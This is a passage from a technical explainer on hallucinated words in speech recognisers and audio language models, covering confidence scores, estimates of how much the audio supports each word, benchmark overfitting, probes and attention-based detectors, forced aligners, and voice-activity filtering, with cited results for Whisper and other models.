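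Entropy did better at detecting hallucinations in audio language models. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, tested it on Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, mainly as a baseline for their own method. On parliamentary speeches, average entropy reached an F1 of 0.50 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.42 for Voxtral, where random flagging would score 0.06. On telephone calls, it reached 0.58 and 0.55.

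On the telephone calls, entropy detected 83 per cent of Qwen2-Audio's hallucinations, but more than half of the transcripts it flagged were false alarms. Waldendorf and colleagues think entropy works better on calls because noisy conversation makes the models less certain. Hallucinations were also much more common in the calls, which by itself raises F1. Random flagging there had an F1 of 0.29 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.22 for Voxtral.

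They also tested perplexity, which is the average log-probability in another form:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability)

For Qwen2-Audio on parliamentary speeches, this measure also had an F1 of 0.50. That is hard to reconcile with the 23.6 per cent that Jasiński and colleagues found using the same measure and two others. The models and recordings differ, but the labels may matter more. Waldendorf and colleagues labelled most of their data automatically, with a strict threshold that missed more than half of the hallucinations in a human-annotated sample. The transcripts it caught were largely ones that had gone badly wrong. The HALAS annotators also marked single invented words, which can barely change an average over a whole sentence. Average scores are therefore probably much better at detecting badly wrong transcripts than at detecting small, fluent additions to good ones.

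### What confidence is good for

Confidence scores are still useful. Even Whisper's raw probabilities were higher for a correct word than for a wrong one about 69 to 86 per cent of the time in the English collections that Aggarwal and colleagues used. An editor who doesn't have time to check a whole transcript will find far more errors by starting with the lowest scores than by reading at random. Developers also use the scores to choose which automatic transcripts are good enough for training another model, where a few confident mistakes may do little harm.

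Scores from audio language models are similarly useful when the models answer questions about recordings. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested four such models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability of the first token, usually the letter of the chosen answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.740. Methods that need more computation, such as asking the model ten times and measuring how much its answers varied, did slightly worse.

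Grace and Wang then removed the recordings and left only the questions and answer options. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, from 57.7 to about 40 per cent. Average entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.016, from about 0.058. That is an increase of more than a quarter, so removing the sound did affect the scores. But the models still put most of their probability on a few tokens without the recordings, and the AUROC of the first-token probability fell by 0.108, which means the score became less reliable when the models had to guess.

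Grace and Wang also compared each model's confidence when given the recording and when given silence instead. They say this measures "how much of that confidence the audio is responsible for", which is different from how likely the answer is to be right.

In the made-up choice between "violins" and "violence", confidence was higher when the word could not be heard. "Violins" scored 69 per cent in the clear recording, while "violence" scored 90 per cent when noise drowned out the word and left only the prior.

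Even if both scores are perfectly calibrated, an editor who checks the lowest scores first will replay "violins", which the microphone picked up clearly, and skip "violence", which it didn't. A single score can't rank the words both by how likely they are to be right, which puts "violence" higher, and by how well the audio supports them, which puts "violins" higher.

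## How can we measure whether a word came from the audio or from context?

Measuring how much the audio supported a word takes two probabilities: the one the recogniser gives the word with the recording, and the one it would give the word from the preceding text alone. Logarithms turn the comparison into a sum:

log p(word | context, audio) = log p(word | context) + audio's contribution

The audio's contribution is therefore the logarithm of a ratio:

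audio's contribution = log [p(word | context, audio) / p(word | context)]

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals p(audio | word, context) / p(audio | context). It compares how well the recording fits this word with how well it fits, on average, the words that might have come next. If the recording fits them all equally well, the ratio is 1 and the contribution is zero.

Suppose a recogniser transcribing a cooking video writes "bowl" after "In a large mixing" and "cardamom" after "then add the". The probabilities below are made up. Contributions are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so doubling a probability adds 0.69 nats.

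| Word | With audio | Without audio | Ratio | Audio's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bowl | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.06 nats |
| cardamom | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 4.1 nats |

The recording supports "cardamom" far more than "bowl", even though "bowl" has the higher confidence score. The sound made "cardamom" 60 times more probable and "bowl" only 6 per cent more probable.

By the same calculation, "violins" gets 1.9 nats in the clear recording. In the recording where noise drowned out the word, "violence" gets exactly zero, despite its confidence score of 90 per cent. In the muffled recording, "violence" gets −0.1 nats, because the sound slightly favoured "violins".

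The audio's contribution can be small even when the speaker says the word clearly. Since no probability can exceed 1, a word that already has a probability of 0.85 can gain at most 0.16 nats. Comparing odds would avoid this ceiling. If clear audio raised the probability of "bowl" from 0.85 to 0.99, the contribution would be only 0.15 nats, but the odds would rise more than 17-fold.

### Estimating what the recogniser expects

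An encoder-decoder has no separate language model to supply p(word | context). In principle, averaging its output over every recording that could accompany the text so far would recover the missing term:

p(word | context) = Σ p(word | context, recording) × p(recording | context)

Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* that nobody can compute the sum, because it runs over all possible recordings. Researchers have to approximate it.

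Researchers developed the main approximations for a different purpose, adapting recognisers to new kinds of speech. A recogniser trained on online videos has the wrong expectations for spoken search queries. The simplest correction, called shallow fusion, is to train a language model on text from the new field and add its log-probabilities to the recogniser's. The total still includes the old prior, which can conflict with the new one.

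The density-ratio method takes the old prior out first:

score = log p(words | audio) − log p_old(words) + log p_new(words)

Subtracting the old prior leaves an estimate of the acoustic evidence, apart from a constant shared by every candidate sentence. Adding the new prior then applies Bayes' rule for the new field. The derivation assumes that the same words sound roughly alike in both fields.

For *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, researchers at Google used a recogniser trained on 190,000 hours of YouTube audio. They estimated its prior by training a language model on the transcripts of that audio, and trained another on 21 million voice-search queries. On voice search, the recogniser had a word error rate of 17.5 per cent by itself, 14.5 per cent with shallow fusion and 12.5 per cent with the density ratio. The method is still in use, though *Merging the Knowledge of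 LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes the computation needed to run both language models at every step of the search.

A method can improve transcripts without estimating the prior accurately. When the Google researchers gave both language models the same weight, the error rate on their tuning recordings was 13.1 per cent at half weight and 16.3 per cent at the full weight that Bayes' rule calls for. Developers adapting a recogniser can choose the weight that gives the lowest error rate. Someone measuring the audio's contribution to a word has no error rate to tune against, so any error in the estimated prior becomes an error in the measurement.

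Meng and colleagues also object that the separate language model has its own parameters, so its predictions from context may differ from the recogniser's. The method also requires the recogniser's training transcripts, which OpenAI has not released for Whisper.

Internal language model estimation avoids both problems by using the recogniser's own decoder. At each token, cross-attention normally gives the decoder a context vector, which is a weighted summary of the encoder's output. Meng and colleagues replaced that vector with zeros and treated the decoder's output as the prior. The idea came from *Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer (HAT)* (2020), which describes a recogniser designed to keep its internal language model separable. Meng and colleagues extended the idea to existing recognisers without retraining them.

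They tested it on an encoder-decoder trained on 30,000 hours of Microsoft recordings, such as voice searches and meetings. On clean audiobooks, which were not in its training data, the word error rate was 8.61 per cent. Shallow fusion lowered it to 5.33 per cent, the density ratio to 5.09 per cent and internal language model estimation to 4.87 per cent.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A decoder trained on real speech has probably never received a context vector of zeros, so its response may not reflect its usual predictions. One check is to measure its perplexity on ordinary transcripts. A perplexity of 100 means the decoder was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

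Meng and colleagues measured the perplexity of their models with zeros as input. It was 796.7 for the encoder-decoder and 99.4 for the transducer, which has a separate text network. A separate language model trained on the same transcripts had a perplexity of 30.1, and random guessing would give about 4,000. They concluded that the decoder of an encoder-decoder doesn't work well as a language model by itself.

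The zeros may have been much of the problem. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning*, left the decoder unchanged and trained only a replacement for the context vector, to make real transcripts as probable as possible. They tried one fixed vector for every token, and a small network that produced a new vector at each step. The table gives the perplexities for a recurrent encoder, an older type that processes the sound in sequence, and for a Transformer, the type Whisper uses.

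| Replacement for the audio | Recurrent encoder | Transformer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 387 | 6,247 |
| One learned vector | 266 | 528 |
| Small network | 235 | 428 |

The vocabulary had 7,000 tokens, so the output with a Transformer encoder and zeros was close to random guessing. A single fixed vector can add little knowledge of language, so the fall to 528 must come mostly from what the decoder had already learned. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between encoders to the values in their context vectors. The recurrent encoder's values were symmetric around zero, between −1 and 1, while the Transformer's were irregular and had a wider range.

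The resulting error makes invented words look well supported by the audio. If a zeroed decoder assigned equal probability to 7,000 tokens, the estimated prior for "bowl" would be 1 in 7,000 instead of 0.85, and the audio's apparent contribution would rise from 0.06 to 8.7 nats.

An average of real inputs is closer than zeros to what the decoder saw in training. Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models*, replaced the zeros with the average context vector over all the training data. On telephone conversations, this lowered the perplexity from 114 to 39, and using a small trained network instead lowered it to 26. On audiobooks, the average lowered it only from 741 to 662, while the trained network lowered it to 311.

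Lower perplexity doesn't prove that an estimate is better. A network trained to minimise perplexity makes the decoder act as the best language model it can be, which may be better than the one it relies on when it has audio. Zeineldeen and colleagues kept their network very small so that it would not learn a language model of its own. The word error rates do support the trained replacements. In two of Liu and colleagues' tests, the best weight for the zero-input prior was zero, so subtracting it didn't help, while subtracting the learned priors reduced errors.

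Some of these estimates also become less reliable on unfamiliar speech. According to *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), zeros are a reasonable input when a normalisation layer keeps the encoder's average output near zero, but this may not hold for speech from a different field.

Even a perfect replacement for the encoder's output would not completely separate sound from expectation. Glazer and colleagues found that Whisper's encoder also represents context and meaning, and that disrupting parts of it often made the transcription more faithful to the sound. Blanking the encoder's output therefore removes some of the recogniser's expectations along with the audio, and the calculation attributes the effect of both to the audio.

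Running the whole recogniser on a silent recording keeps the encoder in use, and some audio language models subtract the output of such a run as they generate text. But silence is evidence that nobody spoke. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) gave recognisers silence and part of a correct transcript. Moonshine assigned a 76 per cent probability to ending the text there, Granite Speech 61 per cent and Qwen3-ASR 25 per cent, while the others assigned almost none.

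If the end marker took 76 per cent of the probability, the probability of "bowl" would fall from 0.85 to 0.20, and the audio's apparent contribution would rise to 1.5 nats. Lebryk and colleagues avoided this by removing the end marker from the calculations with and without audio and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

Another option is to replace the recording with an unrelated one. *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs* (2026) averages a model's accuracy on silence and on a randomly chosen clip, then subtracts this from its accuracy with the right recording. A random clip sounds natural, but it may contain words that mislead the model. Averaging makes the result depend less on the quirks of either substitute. But the measure covers a whole set of questions and can't show where a particular word came from.

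### Silencing one word at a time

Removing the whole recording also doesn't show which part of it mattered. In October 2026, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, introduced a measure that removes only the stretch containing the word. They call it Acoustic Evidence Contribution (AEC) and calculate it as follows:

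1. An alignment program finds where each word of the correct transcript occurs in the recording.
2. The researchers replace one word's stretch of audio with silence, with 20-millisecond fades to avoid clicks.
3. They run the model on the original recording and on the edited one. Both times they supply the correct transcript up to the token being scored, so the preceding text is identical.
4. They measure how far the log-probability of the word's tokens falls.

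Write x for the original recording, x′ for the edited one, and b₁, b₂ and so on for the tokens of the correct transcript. For a word of K tokens:

AEC = (1/K) × Σ [log p(bₜ | b₁, …, bₜ₋₁, x) − log p(bₜ | b₁, …, bₜ₋₁, x′)]

The sum covers the word's own tokens, and dividing by K stops a word from scoring higher just because it has more tokens. For a phrase, Sailor and colleagues average the scores of its words. They count a contribution as high if it exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, meaning the original audio made the word more than twice as probable per token. If silencing "cardamom" and "bowl" gave the probabilities in the earlier table, only "cardamom" would count as high.

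Sailor and colleagues tested six models on 8,927 words and short phrases, each from a different recording. The recordings came from TED talks, the AMI meetings and the harder part of the LibriSpeech audiobooks. The table covers single words that the models transcribed correctly from the original audio, and both rates are averages over the three collections.

| Model | Parameters | Correct words with low contribution | Word error rate |
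|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 8.3 billion | 33.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 billion | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 36.4% | 9.8% |
| Voxtral Small | 24.3 billion | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 2.3 billion | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| MERaLiON-3-ASR | 3.3 billion | 48.7% | 8.1% |

Between a third and a half of the correct words were therefore not much less probable when their own sound was missing. On individual collections, the share ranged from 29 per cent for Qwen3-ASR on meetings to 57 per cent for MERaLiON-3-ASR on TED talks.

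These shares may not match those in ordinary speech, because the researchers deliberately included many numbers and long words. Function words such as "the" and "of" made up only 15 per cent of the sample. They are more common in ordinary speech and usually easier to predict, so the share of low-contribution words could well be higher there.

Word error rate was almost unrelated to the share of low-contribution words. Across the 18 combinations of model and collection, the rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Granite Speech, for example, made the fewest errors but had the second-highest share of these words. Eighteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives no reason to treat a low error rate as a sign that a model relies closely on the sound.

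To test whether AEC predicts what a model writes, Sailor and colleagues let each model transcribe the edited recordings freely. They sorted the correctly transcribed words and phrases into fifths by AEC. Depending on the collection, 76 to 83 per cent of those in the lowest fifth still appeared in the transcripts after their sound was removed, compared with about 1 per cent in the highest fifth.

A strong relationship was likely, because the model will usually write a word that keeps a high probability after the edit. But AEC relies on the correct preceding text, while in free transcription the model had only the text it had already written. The result shows that the score still predicts the output in free transcription.

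The effect was also largely confined to the edited stretch. Nearly 70 per cent of the silenced words and phrases exceeded the twofold threshold, compared with 1.33 per cent of untouched words at least two words away. Replacing the sound with noise or music, rather than silence, separated edited from untouched words about equally well, so this result doesn't depend on how models react to a sudden pause.

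### What a low contribution can mean

AEC requires a correct transcript and a way to align it with the recording, so it is useful for testing recognisers but not for checking a new transcript. It also can't score inserted words, such as the invented mixing bowl, because there is no corresponding audio to silence. It therefore measures how heavily a model relies on context for words that somebody said, but doesn't directly measure how often the model invents words.

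A low score also doesn't prove that the model guessed. If a one-token word keeps a probability above 0.5 after the edit, it can't pass the twofold threshold, because its probability with the original audio would have to exceed 1. The speaker may have said "bowl" clearly, and the model may have used that sound, but the word would still count as low-contribution. Sailor and colleagues therefore describe these words as only weakly sensitive to the removal of their sound, and don't claim that context alone produced them.

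The rest of the recording can also help identify a missing word. Speakers shape their mouths for the next sound before they finish the current one, an overlap called coarticulation. In *Temporal dynamics of coarticulatory cues to prediction*, Lulaci, Söderström and colleagues (2024) played people the first few milliseconds of words beginning with "s". Listeners could use traces of lip rounding in as little as 15 milliseconds of sound to predict which word was coming. A recogniser might similarly use the end of one word to identify the next, even when that next word has been silenced.

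Researchers can reduce this leakage by silencing more than the target. Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consonant Contributions to Word Intelligibility via Acoustic Masking*, removed single consonants from isolated words to find which matter most for recognition, as a guide for speech therapy. They extended each gap by a quarter of the length of each neighbouring sound. Lebryk and colleagues, who silenced whole numbers, added 120 milliseconds of padding, partly because alignment programs misplace word boundaries. Sailor and colleagues report only the short fades, so traces of some words may have remained and lowered their scores. But wider gaps can remove parts of other words, which makes the measure less specific to the target.

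Later words are another source of information. AEC holds the preceding text fixed, but the encoder still receives the speech that follows. If a speaker says "peanut butter" and a researcher silences "peanut", the model can still guess the missing word from context, using the sound of "butter" in the audio.

### Audio that helps without containing the word

Conversely, a recording can raise the probability of a word it doesn't contain. Lebryk and colleagues, at the voice-AI company Hume AI, found this while investigating whether recognisers had adapted too closely to public benchmarks. They chose positions where the audio doesn't determine the official transcript, then tested whether 11 openly available models still matched it.

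Some of these positions were mistakes in the official transcripts of VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. For example, the transcripts often leave out a speaker's opening "Thank you, Mr President". To find such mistakes, Lebryk and colleagues looked for places where four models agreed with one another but not with the transcript. In a subset checked by human annotators, the annotators had also marked 93 per cent of these mistakes.

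The six models with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli reproduced 18 to 30 per cent of the mistakes. No other model reproduced more than 10 per cent, and Whisper large-v3 reproduced 2 per cent. Using models to find the mistakes could have skewed this comparison, but the human annotations produced almost the same ranking.

The models could often transcribe the missing words in other circumstances. Cohere Transcribe never wrote the opening courtesy when given the full clip, but did so 94 per cent of the time when given only the opening seconds. It therefore left the courtesy out of the full clip even though it could recognise the sound. Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of the clips cut its rate of reproducing mistakes from 30 to 6 per cent, while adding another VoxPopuli speech left the rate about the same. The model evidently transcribed differently depending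 on the voices or recording conditions.

Spelling provided a similar test. The same spoken word is written "Mr" in VoxPopuli and "Mister" in LibriSpeech. A model that always used one spelling would be wrong on one of the collections, and a model that chose at random would match each about half the time. Six of the 11 models matched both collections significantly more than half the time.

The most direct evidence about measurement comes from silenced numbers. In a sentence such as "we also had 50 international US experts", Lebryk and colleagues silenced "50" and calculated what they call audio lift:

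audio lift = [log p(number | audio, context) − log p(number | silence, context)] / characters in the number

Here, "audio" is the recording with only the number silenced, and "silence" is an entirely silent recording. Dividing by characters instead of tokens makes results comparable across models with different vocabularies. The researchers also silenced the numbers in recordings of a generic synthetic voice reading the same 115 sentences.

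| Recogniser | Lift, original recording | Lift, generic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Canary-Qwen | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| Higgs Audio | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-ASR | −0.60 | −1.14 |

For a two-character number, a lift of 1.52 would mean that the edited recording made the number about 21 times as probable as the silent one did, even though the sound of the number was gone. Some of this is legitimate use of context, because the edited recording also contains the words after the number, while the silent one gives the model only the text before it. That could explain why Whisper had a positive lift with either voice.

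The lift for Cohere Transcribe fell by almost two thirds when a different voice read the same sentence. Later words can't explain that drop, because they didn't change. Lebryk and colleagues attribute it to cues in the benchmark recordings that help the model narrow down the official transcript. They don't know how the models learned to use these cues. It seems unlikely that the models memorised particular speakers, because they were no more likely to reproduce mistakes for speakers who also appeared in the collection's training data.

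A comparison with a completely silent recording therefore measures the combined contribution of everything in the audio that helped, including the voice, the room and the rest of the sentence. AEC would give each of these silenced numbers a contribution of exactly zero, because their audio is already silent and replacing it with silence changes nothing.

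## Can invented words be caught when nobody has a correct transcript?

A hospital or captioning service that wants to flag invented text has no correct transcript to compare against, because it relies on the recogniser to produce one. It does have the recording and the recogniser's output, and if it runs the recogniser on its own computers, it can also inspect the model's internal states.

Jasiński and colleagues tested detectors that need no correct transcript on Whisper large-v3's transcripts of the HALAS earnings calls. Of the transcripts the best one flagged, 58 per cent contained invented words (its precision), and it caught 67 per cent of all the transcripts that contained them (its recall). Its F1, which combines the two, was 62 per cent. If 150 of 1,000 transcripts contained invented words, a detector with these rates would flag 172 transcripts, of which 100 would contain invented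 words.

Precision also depends on how common invented text is. The detector in this example wrongly flags 72 of the 850 transcripts without invented text, or 8.5 per cent. In the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues studied, only 1.4 per cent of segments contained invented text. At that rate, the detector would catch about 9 of the 14 bad transcripts in every 1,000 and raise about 84 false alarms, so only about one flag in ten would be right. It might raise fewer false alarms on easier recordings, since HALAS consists of clips on which recognisers disagreed. Checking the 93 flagged clips would still be much quicker than checking all 1,000.

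### Judging the text alone

The detectors that need the least computation use only the transcript and the length of the recording. Jasiński and colleagues measured how many characters Whisper wrote per second, because invented text can be too long to have been spoken in the time available. They also measured how improbable the text was according to GPT-2, an older language model. Neither measure worked well alone, with AUROCs of 0.682 and 0.660, where guessing gives 0.5. Counting repeated phrases was no better than guessing, probably because only 0.5 per cent of the transcripts contained loops.

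Barański and colleagues compiled a list of stock phrases from Whisper's output over noise. The list detected invented words much better when the detector could check that a phrase was missing from the correct transcript, with an AUROC of 0.776 compared with 0.538 without that check. People on earnings calls often do say "thank you", so the text alone doesn't show which instances Whisper invented.

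Combining the measures helped, but not enough to catch invented words reliably without a correct transcript. A classifier built from many small decision trees reached an F1 of 62.8 per cent when its measures included comparisons with the correct transcript, and 37.7 per cent when they did not. Flagging every transcript in the test set would score about 26 per cent.

Jasiński and colleagues also used large language models to judge the transcripts. Gemini 3.0 Flash had an F1 of 49.3 per cent when given the correct text. Adding Whisper's known stock phrases to the prompt raised this to 56.2 per cent, and adding ten worked examples raised it to 58.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the correct text and adapted the prompt, the score fell to 32.8 per cent. From the transcript alone, a language model can spot a YouTube sign-off in the middle of an earnings call, but it can't tell whether a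 plausible sentence about revenue was invented.

### Reading the decoder's internal states

Probing is a way to find out what information a network's internal states contain. Researchers run the network without changing it, collect the numbers inside one of its layers, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. If a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of those numbers, predicts the property on new recordings, the information is present in an easily readable form.

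Glazer and colleagues used a linear probe to separate speech from other sounds inside Whisper's decoder. The probe was perfectly accurate in many layers, so those layers contain the information needed to tell when nobody is speaking, but this doesn't show that Whisper uses that information when it produces a transcript.

The experiment supports the claim that an outside classifier can recover the difference, but it doesn't show that the decoder uses this information to choose words. It also can't show that the information was present when the decoder began generating text, because the probe read the decoder's state only after the text was complete.

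There is some evidence that related internal states can affect the output. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used non-speech recordings to learn a component of Whisper's decoder states. When they removed that component, Whisper's no-speech probability on such recordings rose.

Recognising that a clip contains no speech is also easier than predicting whether Whisper will transcribe it. Aparin and colleagues trained probes to predict this from the encoder's states, before the decoder writes anything. With varied training sounds, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for large-v3. Results were often much worse when they trained on one collection of noise and tested on another, and in one case Whisper small's AUROC was 0.46, slightly below chance. They took their labels from Whisper's own thresholds, so the probes predicted which clips would pass its filter.

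For recordings of speech, Glazer and colleagues trained a probe to separate Whisper's perfect audiobook transcripts from its worst ones. The probe was 93.4 per cent accurate, but the task excluded transcripts of intermediate quality, and a transcript can have a high word error rate without containing any invented text. When Barański and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the human labels in HALAS, it scored an F1 of 53.1 per cent. Combining three layers raised the score to 56.1 per cent.

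Jasiński and colleagues did better by using the decoder's states at every token instead of only the last. Their network reached 62.1 per cent on the test recordings. They also report 65.5 per cent, which matches a cross-validation result from the training recordings. The middle layers were the most informative.

| Detector | F1 with a correct transcript | F1 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Text measures | 62.8% | 37.7% |
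| Gemini 3.0 Flash with a detailed prompt | 58.7% | 32.8% |
| Decoder states | Not needed | 62.1% |
| Text measures and decoder states combined | 68.3% | Not reported |

The combined detector has the best score, but its text part needs the correct transcript, so the detector can't be used on a recording without one, as Jasiński and colleagues acknowledge. Using the 37.7 per cent version of the text part instead might still improve on the decoder states alone, but probably by much less.

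The decoder-state detector is practical for anyone who runs Whisper on their own machines. A customer of an online transcription service usually receives only the text and perhaps some scores, so the service would have to run the detector.

### Following the model's attention

When a model transcribes correctly, some of its attention heads, the components that weight its inputs, move steadily through the recording. Waldendorf and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) give an example from Voxtral-3B in which a head returned to the start of the recording while the model invented text.

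They used four measures to capture such patterns: the share of attention that goes to the audio instead of the text so far, how little the attention moves between one token and the next, how widely it spreads over the audio, and how widely it spreads over the text. They then trained simple classifiers on 40,000 recordings of parliamentary speeches. The table compares a classifier that used only the audio share with their baseline, average entropy, which they calculated from the models' token probabilities.

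| Model | Recordings | F1, average entropy | F1, attention to audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-3B | Parliament | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Voxtral-3B | Telephone calls | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Parliament | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Telephone calls | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Attention worked better on the kind of speech the classifiers had trained on than on telephone calls. For Qwen2-Audio, the classifier flagged 67 per cent of the calls, although only 20.6 per cent had a hallucination label. Waldendorf and colleagues attribute this mainly to a threshold that did not suit these recordings. A better threshold would help, but attention still ranked these transcripts less well than perplexity did when they compared the methods without fixing a threshold.

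The classifiers also failed on a different task. One trained on transcription flagged 90 per cent of Qwen2-Audio's speech translations as hallucinations, whereas the researchers had labelled 5 per cent as such. Because the labels were skewed towards severe cases, all these scores are little evidence of how well the classifiers detect small insertions.

*NPUsper* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for detecting words invented by Whisper that needs no training. The software, which produces live transcripts on phones and laptops, compares the attention for each content word with the attention for the one before. It finds the point in the recording where attention rose most and the point where it fell most. If the rise comes earlier in the recording than the fall, attention has jumped backwards, and the software treats the word as invented and stops writing. The rule would miss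 an invented word if attention kept moving forward as the decoder wrote it.

### Looking for each word in the recording

A forced aligner, a program that finds where each word of a transcript occurs in a recording, may not expose an invented word. Many aligners have to place every word in order, so they assign the invented word to some stretch of sound even though nobody said it, often by taking time from the words next to it.

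*FuseAlign* (Vaidya, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested six aligners on 73 varied clips. The widely used Montreal Forced Aligner's average timing error rose from 73 to 374 milliseconds when it used Whisper's transcripts instead of hand-corrected ones, even counting only the words that Whisper got right.

They also scored how well the aligners accepted correct words and rejected wrong ones. With Whisper's transcripts, F1 ranged from 95.2 to 97.3 per cent. The scores are high because F1 was calculated for finding correct words, and about 94 per cent of Whisper's words were correct. An aligner that accepted every word would score about 96.8 per cent, and four of the six scored almost exactly that. One of those four was the researchers' own FuseAlign, which has a component for rejecting words that nobody said. They trained this component by inserting random words into transcripts, and it rejects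 a word only if it estimates less than a 10 per cent probability that somebody said it.

An older aligner called Gentle had the highest score by a small margin, and it may be better at catching wrong words than that margin suggests. It wrongly rejected about 2 per cent of the words in hand-corrected transcripts. If it rejected correct words at the same rate in Whisper's transcripts, its score implies that it also rejected about half of the wrong ones. But more than half of the wrong words were substitutions, and many of those may have been mishearings rather than inventions.

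Jasiński and colleagues tested the confidence score from a different aligner on the HALAS earnings calls and found an AUROC of only 0.608. This is weak evidence against alignment in general, because the result comes from one aligner and the score covers a whole transcript, so a single invented word may barely change it.

### Running the recogniser again, or trying another

If a model is guessing, its answer may change the next time. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for text models, describes detectors that generate several answers to the same question and measure how well the answers agree. Some detectors first group the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording alone don't count as disagreement.

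The same idea would have worked on the peanut-butter recording, where Whisper added a mixing bowl in April and an egg wash in May. But rerunning the same model with identical settings usually gives the same text, so the software has to add some randomness to its choice of tokens. Each run also takes as much computation as the original transcription, and unclear speech can produce different wordings even when the model has invented nothing.

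Comparing runs can't reliably expose an invention that the model strongly prefers. In the city-noise test by Wang and colleagues, Whisper's most common output was "so". If it had a 95 per cent chance of writing "so" for a particular clip, five independent runs would all write it 77 per cent of the time. Agreement shows that the output is stable, but a strong language prior can make it stable without any evidence from the audio.

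A second recogniser with different training is a better check. *Sommelier* (2026), which describes a system for preparing speech data to train other models, uses three recognisers, including Whisper. It lines up their transcripts and accepts a word if it appears in at least two of them. Otherwise it keeps Whisper's version, so words that Whisper invented can remain when all three transcripts differ.

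A second recogniser helps less if it invents the same phrases as the first. All seven recognisers in HALAS invented "okay" and "thank you" somewhere in the collection, and a vote can't remove such a phrase if they invent it in the same place. Barański and colleagues found that the three OpenAI models invented especially similar sets of phrases, while Nvidia's Parakeet differed most from the others. A second version of Whisper is therefore likely to be a poor check on the first.

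A second recogniser of a different design can be very effective at catching invented words in recordings without speech. Comparing Whisper's output with that of the CTC model that Wang and colleagues tested would have caught Whisper's invented words on at least 86 per cent of the city-noise clips, because the CTC model wrote nothing for those clips.

Speech is harder, because recognisers also disagree about names, accents and mumbled words. The HALAS clips were those on which the recognisers disagreed most, yet large-v3 had invented text in only 23.8 per cent of them. In the rest, it had made some other kind of error or none at all, so strong disagreement is a reason to listen to a clip but not enough to conclude that text was invented. HALAS can't show how often recognisers agree on an invention, because clips on which they agreed were less likely to be included.

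### Single words that escape every detector

Long inventions are the easiest to catch. Jasiński and colleagues compared the text classifier, the language model and the decoder-state detector on the same test recordings, and gave the first two the correct transcripts. All three caught 39 per cent of the hallucinations, mostly fabrications of several words. All three missed 12 per cent, almost all of them single function words such as "was" and "the".

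The text classifier caught 67 per cent of one-word hallucinations, the decoder-state detector 59 per cent and the language model 40 per cent. Even with the correct transcript, an extra "the" looks much like an ordinary small error. The decoder-state detector did better on recordings longer than eight seconds, where its overall recall was 75 per cent.

The audio may not reveal an invented function word either. Speakers often pronounce function words quickly and faintly, and many are easy to predict from context. Sailor and colleagues found that between a third and a half of correctly transcribed single words depended only weakly on their own stretch of audio. If a real "was" can depend so little on its audio, a detector that looks for this weak dependence will struggle to tell it from an invented one. Most invented function words do little harm, but an invented "not" is just as short and can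 reverse a doctor's instruction.

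## What reduces invented words, and what does each remedy cost?

Most remedies for hallucination make a recogniser write less, which can remove real speech as well as invented text. Judging a remedy therefore requires measuring how much of each it removes.

### Keeping noise away from the recogniser

A voice activity detector gives each short slice of a recording a speech score, and only slices above a threshold reach the recogniser. Raising the threshold removes more noise, but also more faint or breathy speech.

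Barański and colleagues took short recordings that Whisper large-v3 had transcribed correctly, padded them with noise, and tested two detectors on them. Nearly all the errors in the table therefore come from the padding or the remedy. The phrase filter deletes known invented phrases from the finished transcript.

| Treatment | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 68.3% |
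| Whisper's setting for skipping long silences | 39.8% |
| Phrase filter | 17.1% |
| Silero detector | 8.0% |
| Silero detector and phrase filter | 6.5% |

The choice of detector matters. Even with Silero, the error rate was 8.0 per cent on speech that Whisper had originally transcribed correctly. Some of those errors may be words that the detector cut off, but the experiment doesn't separate them from invented words that remained.

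Detectors also make mistakes when a recording contains only noise. Wang and colleagues report that Silero classified 61 per cent of the clips correctly in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that WhisperX, a package that runs a detector before Whisper, reduced the average share of clips that produced any text from 47.2 to 5.2 per cent across three collections of non-speech sound. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Whisper may output no text for a noise clip that gets past the detector.

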